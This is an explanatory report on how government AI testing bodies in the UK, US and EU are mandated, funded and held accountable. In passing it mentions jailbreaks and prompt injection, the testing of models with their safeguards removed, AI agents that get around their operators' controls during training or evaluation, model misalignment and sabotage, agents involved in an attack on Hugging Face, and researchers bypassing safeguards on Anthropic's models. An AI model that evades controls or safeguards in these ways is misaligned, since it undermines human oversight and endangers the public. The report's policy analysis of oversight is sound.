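# Legal mandates and accountability of government bodies that test AI systems

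## What government AI testing bodies do and what a legal mandate contains

A government AI testing body is a public organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, other risks or weak safeguards. The United Kingdom set up the first in November 2023. The United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore then founded institutes modelled on it, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The European Union gave related work to an office of the European Commission. These bodies mostly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though the exact definition varies between laws.

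A government AI testing body's mandate is the set of legal and political instructions that define its purpose, its powers and whom it answers to. Some mandates rest on an act of the legislature, while others consist only of a decision by a minister or president and some funding. Most testing bodies cannot compel companies to cooperate, so much of what they know about unreleased models comes from access that companies chose to give.

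### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, to test whether a model might help novices carry out a cyber-attack, a tester could recruit 80 people with no training in computer security and give them one day to break into a practice network with known flaws. Half of them, chosen at random, may use the model and the internet, while the other half may use only the internet. If 18 of the 40 people with the model get in (45%), against 6 of the 40 without it (15%), the gap is 30 percentage points. Testers call this gap uplift, meaning the help that the model adds to what people could already manage. The estimate is rough because the groups are small, and its 95% margin of error is about 19 points in either direction.

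The numbers are invented, but AISI, the British testing body, describes similar tests in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, with novices or computer science undergraduates as subjects. Good practice for these studies is still unsettled. In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on how to run them, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and asked for comments until 22 February.

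Many evaluations need no human subjects. In an automated benchmark, the tester gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and a program marks the answers. Even for these tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Other tests examine a model's safeguards by measuring how much effort it takes to get the model to comply with a request it should refuse. AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions on their own, are harder to assess. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether the final booking was right, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way.

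Developers frequently give US government testers versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). This helps because when a model refuses a request, testers learn something about its safeguards but very little about what it could do for someone who had bypassed them.

A reassuring result applies only to the conditions tested. If the novices in the example had gained nothing from the model, the tester would know only that these people got little help from this version in one day's work. Attackers with better tools or more patience might get further. AISI therefore does not treat its tests as safety certificates and never endorses a model as safe.

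### Why governments want testers of their own

Developers already test their models, and some also hire outside firms to test them. But the developer decides how much an outside firm sees and can drop the firm, as the Associated Press points out. Officials who rely on these results therefore depend on a process that the company controls.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper for AISI, argued that governments must build their own technical expertise to act responsibly in such a fast-moving field. That expertise is useful mainly for making decisions, since a minister choosing whether to legislate, warn hospitals or do nothing needs an estimate of the danger from someone with no product to sell. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says AISI's findings also inform its dealings with AI companies, national security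 partners and other governments.

Another reason for governments to test AI systems themselves is that some questions about weapons require classified knowledge. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testing organisations lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, as MeriTalk reports in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

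Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked, in the Associated Press report, what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to build their own evaluation systems or hire evaluators. Government testers' security clearances are part of the answer. The rest of his objection stands wherever nobody has settled what should happen after a government tester finds something alarming. AI testing has no settled sequence like the one in American car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards.

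### AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team that began work in April 2023. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park, and took its present name in February 2025. At the summit, governments and leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI's mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of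 the risks of advanced AI, according to its page on the government website, *AI Security Institute*.

Its American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and housed it in NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, welcomed a continuation of the core mission, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described a pivot away from safety. In autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", the center became the Center for Advancing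 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still part of NIST.

CAISSI is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's by the Associated Press's count. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader.

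The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in January 2024 and placed it in its directorate-general for digital policy. Under the EU AI Act, which the EU adopted later that year, the office supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Evaluation is one of several ways the office checks whether a company obeys the law, whereas it is the main work of AISI and CAISI.

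### Testing, standards, regulation and intelligence

People often confuse four kinds of work, and the testing bodies themselves add to the confusion. A tester measures what a system does and reports the result. A standards body gets experts and companies to agree on how to measure or build something. A regulator decides what companies must do and can penalise those that disobey. An intelligence agency collects information that others want to keep hidden, often in secret and with special legal powers.

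CAISI tests AI systems and works on standards. In October 2026 it issued ten practices for handling AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or evaluation, together with the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects sensitive networks. ExecutiveGov describes the practices as voluntary, so a developer that ignores them breaks no rule.

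CAISI's work also comes close to intelligence work. NIST assigns it to assess adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors, and to work with the intelligence community on evaluations. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, required no spying, because Z.ai had released the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, for anyone to download. AISI also has a link to intelligence work, since its partners include the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

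Neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. AISI has called itself a "supplementary layer of oversight", according to the British technology trade association techUK (2024), and it intends its results as early warnings rather than approval. The AI Office, by contrast, can demand changes from a company and ultimately have a model taken off the EU market. A US bill would have an intelligence agency do both the testing and much of a regulator's work. Gottheimer and his Republican colleague Mike Lawler want the NSA to examine powerful models before release, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying them, MeriTalk reports.

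### The questions to ask of a mandate

Who can end a testing body depends on how it was created. A mandate written into a statute, which is an act of the legislature, is called a statutory charter, and only the legislature can repeal it. An executive order is a US president's instruction to the executive branch. It binds agencies, but a later president can revoke it, and it cannot alter a statute. Trump's order replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" shows this limit. He could change the wording of websites, reports and other "non-statutory documents" (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Acts of Congress kept the old term, and he could only have his science adviser propose, within 60 days, legislative language to change them (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*).

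A ministerial decision is even easier to make and undo. AISI took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, set out the change ten days later in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). Neither the name change nor the move to the Cabinet Office required a vote.

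A budget line pays for a testing body's staff and computers, but it gives the body no authority over companies, and the legislature has to renew it. AISI and CAISI depend on executive decisions and funding, although several bills in Congress would give CAISI a statutory charter. A Commission decision created the AI Office, but the AI Act sets its duties. The Commission could therefore reorganise the office and would still have to carry out those duties.

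A legal mandate also defines which systems the body may test and for which dangers. According to techUK, AISI began with misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. In a statement to the UK Parliament a year later, Kyle said it focused on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. He presented this as what the team had always done, but the change in wording shows how much the description of a body without a charter depends on the minister of the day. Kyle also wanted AISI to test models from any country, open or closed.

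A testing body can get access to a model through a voluntary agreement, in which a developer lets it examine the model although no law requires this. CAISI signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Edwards, they cover testing both before public release (pre-deployment testing) and afterwards, and CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. The alternative is coercive power, the legal authority to make someone give access, hand over information or stop an activity, backed by a penalty or by force. The AI Office has such powers over model providers, backed by fines. The US government has so far relied on voluntary access. In an order of 2 June 2026, Trump told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access, and he expressly ruled out mandatory licensing on that basis, according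 to MeriTalk.

A mandate should also specify what the body must report and what it must keep secret. Publication lets outsiders check the work, but a detailed account of a dangerous capability can help people reproduce it, and a developer that knows the test in advance can prepare its model to pass. AISI therefore keeps its methods confidential and publishes selected results, according to techUK. Where no law requires reports, a body can stop publishing them, as CAISI did in 2026. By August, members of Congress were asking why.

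Rules for staff deserve more attention than they get. Testers see trade secrets and handle models with the safeguards off, and many of the people qualified for the job have worked, or may want to work, for the companies they examine. The rules have to cover what shares testers may own, which secrets they must keep and where they may work next. All three bodies start from the general law for public servants, which legislators wrote without AI testing in mind.

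Finally, a testing body can be subject to accountability, oversight or both. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Oversight is scrutiny by someone outside the body's chain of command. A director whom a minister can dismiss is accountable even if no outsider examines the work, while a parliamentary committee whose questions go unanswered exercises oversight without securing accountability. The formal chain of command may not show everyone to whom staff report. CAISI is formally part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

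The position of the three bodies in early December 2026, in brief:

| Question | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2023 | November 2023 (announced) | January 2024 |
| Parent | Cabinet Office | NIST, Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision | Executive-branch decision | Commission decision; duties in the AI Act |
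| Who can end it | The government | The executive branch | The Commission; EU legislators for the duties |
| What it may test | Models of any origin, for security risks | US and foreign models, for national security risks | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Access | Voluntary agreements; open models | Voluntary agreements; open models | Legal demand, backed by fines |
| Reports and secrecy | Publishes selected results | Publishes at its discretion | Confidentiality rules in the AI Act |
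| Staff rules | Civil service rules | Federal ethics law | EU staff regulations |
| Outside checks | Parliament, National Audit Office | Congress and its audit office | European Parliament, EU courts and auditors |

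## How the bodies were created, and what a statute would change

AISI, CAISI and the AI Office all began with an executive decision, but legislation followed within months only in the EU. The US Congress has considered a charter for CAISI since 2024 but has not passed one.

### How Britain runs AISI without an act

A UK minister can set up a research team without first asking Parliament. Ministers act on behalf of the Crown, which may do most ordinary things a private person may do, such as hiring staff, signing contracts and renting computers, unless a statute forbids it. Government lawyers call this the Ram doctrine, after Granville Ram, the government's chief legislative drafter, who set it out in a 1945 memorandum. Lawyers still argue about the doctrine's limits, but it clearly covers a unit of civil servants that studies AI models.

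The doctrine also explains why AISI has to ask companies for access. A minister who relies on the Ram doctrine, like a private person, can negotiate to see an unreleased model but cannot order a company to produce it. Compelling access would require an act of Parliament.

Parliament must approve government spending, but the Supply and Appropriation Acts it passes each year set large totals for broad purposes and leave each department to divide its share, so a small unit rarely faces a vote of its own. Ministers should seek specific legislation for a costly function that will continue for years, under a convention from a 1932 agreement between the Treasury and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. For AISI, they could cite the Science and Technology Act 1965, which gives ministers a general power to pay for scientific research.

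No act fixed AISI's place in government, so the prime minister was able to move it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 when he broke up the science department. The culture department now sponsors the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the science department had proposed, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. During debates on the bill, Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Mondaq links the amendments to the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which about 700 AI agents took part. If Parliament passed such amendments, AISI would have at least some functions that a prime minister could not remove by reorganising departments.

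### How the US center came out of NIST's general powers

The Commerce Department also used existing powers, though these come from statutes. Section 272 of title 15 of the US Code authorises the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, to do what NIST's purposes require, including improving methods of measurement and helping industry develop technology. Section 278h-1, which Congress added in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, more specifically directs NIST to support measurement research, technical standards and a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI.

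Neither section requires a center. The secretary may gather the work in one, rename it or spread it among NIST's laboratories.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST much of its early work on AI safety. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute survived because NIST's own authority did not depend on the order. Its mission was easier to change. When the Commerce Department relaunched the institute as CAISI that June, the department complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed under the pretext of national security, according to *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, by the American engineering society ASME. NIST now lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments among the center's tasks.

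The renaming in autumn 2026 changed less. Trump's order defined "super intelligence" as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

### Where legislation followed: the EU, South Korea and Japan

A Commission decision of January 2024 made the AI Office part of the Commission's staff. The AI Act then gave the Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose models and required it to entrust this work to the AI Office. The office therefore has no legal personality or powers separate from the Commission's.

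South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute, before the country had a general AI law. An article of the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate such an institute to protect the public and maintain trust in AI. This gives the institute a legal basis but does not oblige the minister to keep it open.

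Japan founded its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry. Japan's 2025 AI law created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and set general principles for research and use. It did not establish the institute, which still exists by government decision and relies on its host agency's powers.

### The House bill to charter the American center

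The most advanced American proposal is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. Its main sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced it on 18 June 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). A week later the House Science Committee replaced the bill's text with a revised version (*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, 2026), added three amendments and approved the result 29 to 0.

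The bill would require the commerce secretary to establish a center at NIST within 60 days of enactment. It uses "shall" where the Korean law uses "may". The center would be called the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name in about three years, and its initials would go back to CAISI. The entry for the act's table of contents still uses "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

#### Duties

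The center would have to measure the risks of AI systems to national and economic security, help companies and agencies exchange information about those risks, and support American leadership in AI. The director's duties are more detailed. They include:

- evaluating and improving defences against seven kinds of attack, among them jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material a model reads;
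- evaluating systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, a category that in US law covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea;
- arranging voluntary agreements for evaluations with companies outside those countries;
- supporting NIST's laboratories in developing voluntary standards, and assessing whether companies adopt them;
- comparing American AI capabilities with those of adversaries.

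Most of the duties in the bill match what NIST already assigns to CAISI. The bill omits the task of opposing foreign regulation, but a director could probably continue it, since the last duty listed allows any other action the director considers necessary to carry out the center's activities, including support for American leadership.

All seven attacks on the list involve someone tampering with a model, stealing from it or tricking it. The list does not include models that misbehave without an attacker. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat and co-sponsor, proposed adding "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" in the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. She withdrew the amendment, which also covered risks to children.

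The committee did accept three narrower additions. According to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, a record of the session, they concern standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their outputs, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. These additions and a clause that lets the director evaluate "any relevant" AI system permit the study of misaligned models but do not require the director to pursue it.

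#### Which systems the center would cover

The bill would let the center, rather than Congress, decide which AI systems matter most. The center would have 180 days from enactment to publish a definition and could update it later. This is sensible because a threshold based on computing power or cost can be out of date within a year or two. But officials would also set much of their own remit, because the definition determines which companies can sign agreements and which systems the center must help to protect.

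The committee changed this clause more than any other part of the bill. In the 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the center was to define a "covered frontier system" by the capabilities it must have. The approved version uses the term "covered artificial intelligence system" and calls for the characteristics and capabilities of systems "with national or economic security implications". A specialised protein-design model might meet this test without being among the most capable general-purpose models. The bill does not define economic security, so the category could become very broad.

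The new version also requires the center to coordinate the definition with the president's science adviser, the director of national intelligence and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA. Those officials know things about threats that NIST does not. But the timetable is tight, because the secretary has three months to appoint a director, who could then have as little as about three months to agree on a definition with the other agencies.

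#### Leadership and hiring

The secretary would choose the director, who must have suitable experience. The bill gives the director no fixed term or protection against dismissal, but it does provide a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That could matter because the center can currently attend such meetings only if invited.

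To compete with AI companies for staff, the secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, which is just under $300,000 a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* describes the limit of 15 as applying only to these experts, which is surely what the drafters meant. But the measure allows no more than 15 appointments "under this subsection", and the same subsection contains the power to appoint all the center's other staff. Read literally, it could restrict the whole center to 15 new appointments.

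Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it because he did not yet know the right number. Correcting "subsection" to "paragraph" would at least make clear whom the cap covers.

#### Money and the end date

The bill authorises appropriations of $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. This authorisation sets a ceiling on spending, and the center receives nothing until Congress provides the money in a separate appropriations act.

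The bill also has a sunset clause, under which the center's charter would expire five years after enactment unless the legislature renewed it. If the bill became law in December 2026, the charter would expire in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal year 2032, even though the bill's final authorisation covers that whole year.

Before then, the secretary could choose to study whether to move the center to another Commerce Department agency or make it an agency of its own, outside NIST. If the secretary does, Congress must receive the study within 30 days, along with any recommendations for more money or different powers.

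### How much money the center needs

Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call, although no law had established it. The Associated Press puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. The House bill would therefore at most double the American center's budget, leaving it with about a quarter of AISI's.

Hardly anyone in the debate argues that $20 million is enough. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, and Obernolte said it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. At the committee's session in June, Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would exceed AISI's budget by about a quarter. The committee's Republican chairman, Babin, supported the increase and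 thought the right figure might be higher than any proposed, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*.

Obernolte nevertheless withdrew this amendment too. Babin had warned against authorising the center in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill", and Obernolte expected a better estimate by the time the House was ready to vote. Both may be right about tactics, but the committee approved $20 million even though its chairman and the bill's lead sponsor want $100 million or more. A charter by itself will therefore not close the funding gap with Britain.

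### The competing bills after the midterm elections

H.R. 9363 overlaps with a larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft would have established the center in law, with $100 million, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). For three years, it would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models. Outside organisations would have audited developers and reported the results to the center, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

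As a single bill, the draft would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. Its drafters split it up instead, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules for developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the act's main tools as audits and transparency reports. The act regulates companies, while the center's charter is in H.R. 9363.

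In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. It would put the center into law to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and evaluations, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The bill emphasizes innovation more than the House bill does, and much of its text concerns testbeds at national laboratories, prize competitions and public datasets for training AI.

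| Bill | What it would do for the center | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Five-year charter; up to $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 | Approved by the House Science Committee, 29–0, on 25 June; awaiting a vote of the full House |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Charter with a $100 million figure; a role in receiving audits | Split into separate bills |
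| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Rules for developers; charter left to H.R. 9363 | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Charter centred on voluntary standards and evaluations; testbeds with national laboratories | Introduced in the Senate on 26 February |

The November 2026 elections changed the prospects of all these bills. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. Obernolte said in September that the separate pieces could be combined for a floor vote in December, Saxena reported. If that fails, he will have to try again as a member of the minority party.

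A charter for the center should survive the change of majority better than the rest of the package. Foushee helped introduce H.R. 9363, and everyone who voted on it in committee, from both parties, supported it. The dispute is over state law. Trahan now wants federal rules to override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She published an outline on 19 November but no bill text. Obernolte has not signed on to her changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte proposed combining the charter with the federal rules, which would give it a larger bill to pass with but also tie it to the most divisive question in American AI policy.

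A popular charter has failed before. In 2024 Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored a bill for a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". The same committee approved it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, but it never became law. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January and is drafting a new bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, so the idea has at least one influential supporter in the next Congress.

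### What a statute protects

Supporters of a charter want to protect the center from any single commerce secretary. H.R. 9363 would largely protect its existence. A secretary could no longer abolish the center or divide its work among other parts of NIST, and only Congress could move it out of NIST or remove a duty from the list. A president also could not change its legal name without Congress.

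The duties would be less secure than the center itself, because they are worded broadly. The bill does not require a minimum number of evaluations or a test of every important model. A center that ran a few evaluations a year, mostly of Chinese systems, could plausibly claim to comply. The bill also leaves publication of results to the director, so outsiders might struggle to tell how much work the center was doing.

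Even when a statute creates a body, the legislature decides separately whether to fund it. For example, the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, and it closed. Because Congress never repealed the act, the office still exists in law but has no budget or staff.

A statute does not guarantee staff either. Congress recognised the foreign aid agency USAID as an independent body in a 1998 act. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes, dismissed nearly all its staff and moved what was left into the State Department, even though the act remained in force. USAID was a much larger and more controversial target than a small center at NIST, so its case does not show that the same is likely to happen to the center.

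The leadership provisions in H.R. 9363 are weaker still. They set a three-month deadline for the first appointment but none for filling later vacancies, which matters because the center has already been without a permanent leader.

The British experience is also a reason not to overstate the importance of a statute. AISI has no statute, yet it has far more money than its American counterpart and has survived a change of government, a change of name and the abolition of its department. Ministers of both main parties wanted it. CAISI also survived the change from Biden to Trump without a statute, because the new administration found a use for it. No government in either country has yet tried to close its testing body, so neither case shows how well such a body would survive without political support.

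A charter would matter most if a secretary lost interest in the center. The secretary would then have to ask Congress to abolish it, or weaken it under the scrutiny of congressional committees. The authorised sum would give the center's supporters a figure to cite in each year's budget negotiations. But Congress could still assign the most important testing to another body, as the Gottheimer and Lawler bill would do by giving mandatory reviews to the NSA. And when the five years ran out, the center would again depend on NIST's general statutes and the secretary's goodwill, as it does today.

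## Testing by agreement, without legal compulsion

Even with a charter, the American center would have to ask developers for access to unreleased models, as AISI does, and they could refuse.

### How a voluntary test works

The testing body and the developer first sign an agreement that settles, in general terms, what the testers may see and how they must protect it. The developer then decides for each new model what to hand over and when.

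The form of access determines what testers can learn. Testers using the public interface send prompts to a model as any customer would, with its safeguards on. AISI's first published results, from May 2024, covered five models already available to the public. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and none could do complex, time-consuming tasks without human supervision, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

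A developer can also supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure the model's capabilities directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further and given researchers from both institutes access to training data and classifiers, according to CyberScoop. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A tester who can examine one may be able to work out why an attack got past it and look for similar attacks. Internal documents, such as the developer's own test results, can show testers where to concentrate. Outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

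Testers also need time, but the developer usually chooses both the day it hands over the model and the launch date. An automated benchmark can fit into a few days, but a study with human subjects takes much longer to organise. A short window therefore favours the quickest tests, which may not be the most informative about the danger. The developer may also keep changing the model before launch, so the version released to the public can differ from the one tested.

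The testers send their findings to the developer. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Davies, an AISI researcher, told the newspaper that developers "try to fix it, report something back to us." A developer may also fix only part of the problem or release the model without fixing anything, and neither AISI nor the American center can stop it.

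### What is public about the agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American agreements in August 2024, letting the government examine major new models before release (Feiner, *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. CAISI announced then that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A new administration can therefore change the purpose of the testing without changing the law, if the companies agree.

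According to CAISI's announcement, evaluators from across the government can also take part in testing, so people outside CAISI may see a model. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who work on AI and national security. The agreements allow tests in classified environments. CAISI had already evaluated some highly capable unreleased models.

Microsoft reached a similar agreement with AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The company said the work would include testing its frontier models and their safeguards, and helping to reduce risks to national security and public safety.

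These announcements omit much of what an outsider would want to know. CAISI's announcement contains no minimum number of days for a test, no rule for deciding which models qualify and no procedure for a company that wants to withdraw. The Commerce Department then removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

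Anthropic was more specific in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), where it promised the US government expanded early access to some models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for tests. The promise covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic did not say who would decide whether a model meets that description.

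### The June 2026 order on early access

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409, was an attempt to turn these separate arrangements into a common procedure. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), imposes duties on agencies and none on companies. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to do two things:

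- develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model";
- design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model crosses the threshold, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will use it early.

The government gets its 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to those trusted partners, who may include operators of critical infrastructure. The public may get the model later still. In return for this access, the government must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.

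The director of the NSA decides which models the order covers. The order does not mention CAISI, and the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, is only one of the officials the lead agencies must consult. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suggests that evaluations under the order may still build on CAISI's existing work.

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. The order also sets out no procedure to follow if the government finds a serious danger. Officials could ask the developer to wait, but the section on early access does not give them the power to require it to.

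That section also rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. This gives companies limited protection, because a later clause preserves every power that other laws give federal departments. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

Only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details of the resulting framework, according to a report on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. The framework may be less voluntary than the order implies. Lists of early-access partners for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models now need explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relies on CNBC's anonymous sources. A White House official told CNBC that participation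 was voluntary and that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases".

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). None of these is a government tester, so the accord did not add to the government's access.

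### Voluntary agreements in the House bill

H.R. 9363, the bill to charter the American center, would give voluntary agreements a basis in law. The June House draft would require the director to set up a process for agreements on "classified and unclassified evaluations" of risks to national or economic security, and it names cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The center could sign agreements with developers and also with organisations able to evaluate frontier systems, so it could bring in a specialist testing firm.

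The director would have to offer the process, but companies could choose whether to use it. The draft denies the director any regulatory or enforcement authority. It also forbids federal, state, local and tribal governments to use the information a company provides to regulate the company's related activities.

The draft's ban would make companies more willing to share bad news. But if the center learned from a developer's documents that a safeguard did not work, a regulator could not act on those documents and would have to establish that fact from another source.

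### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous capabilities.

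Then the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

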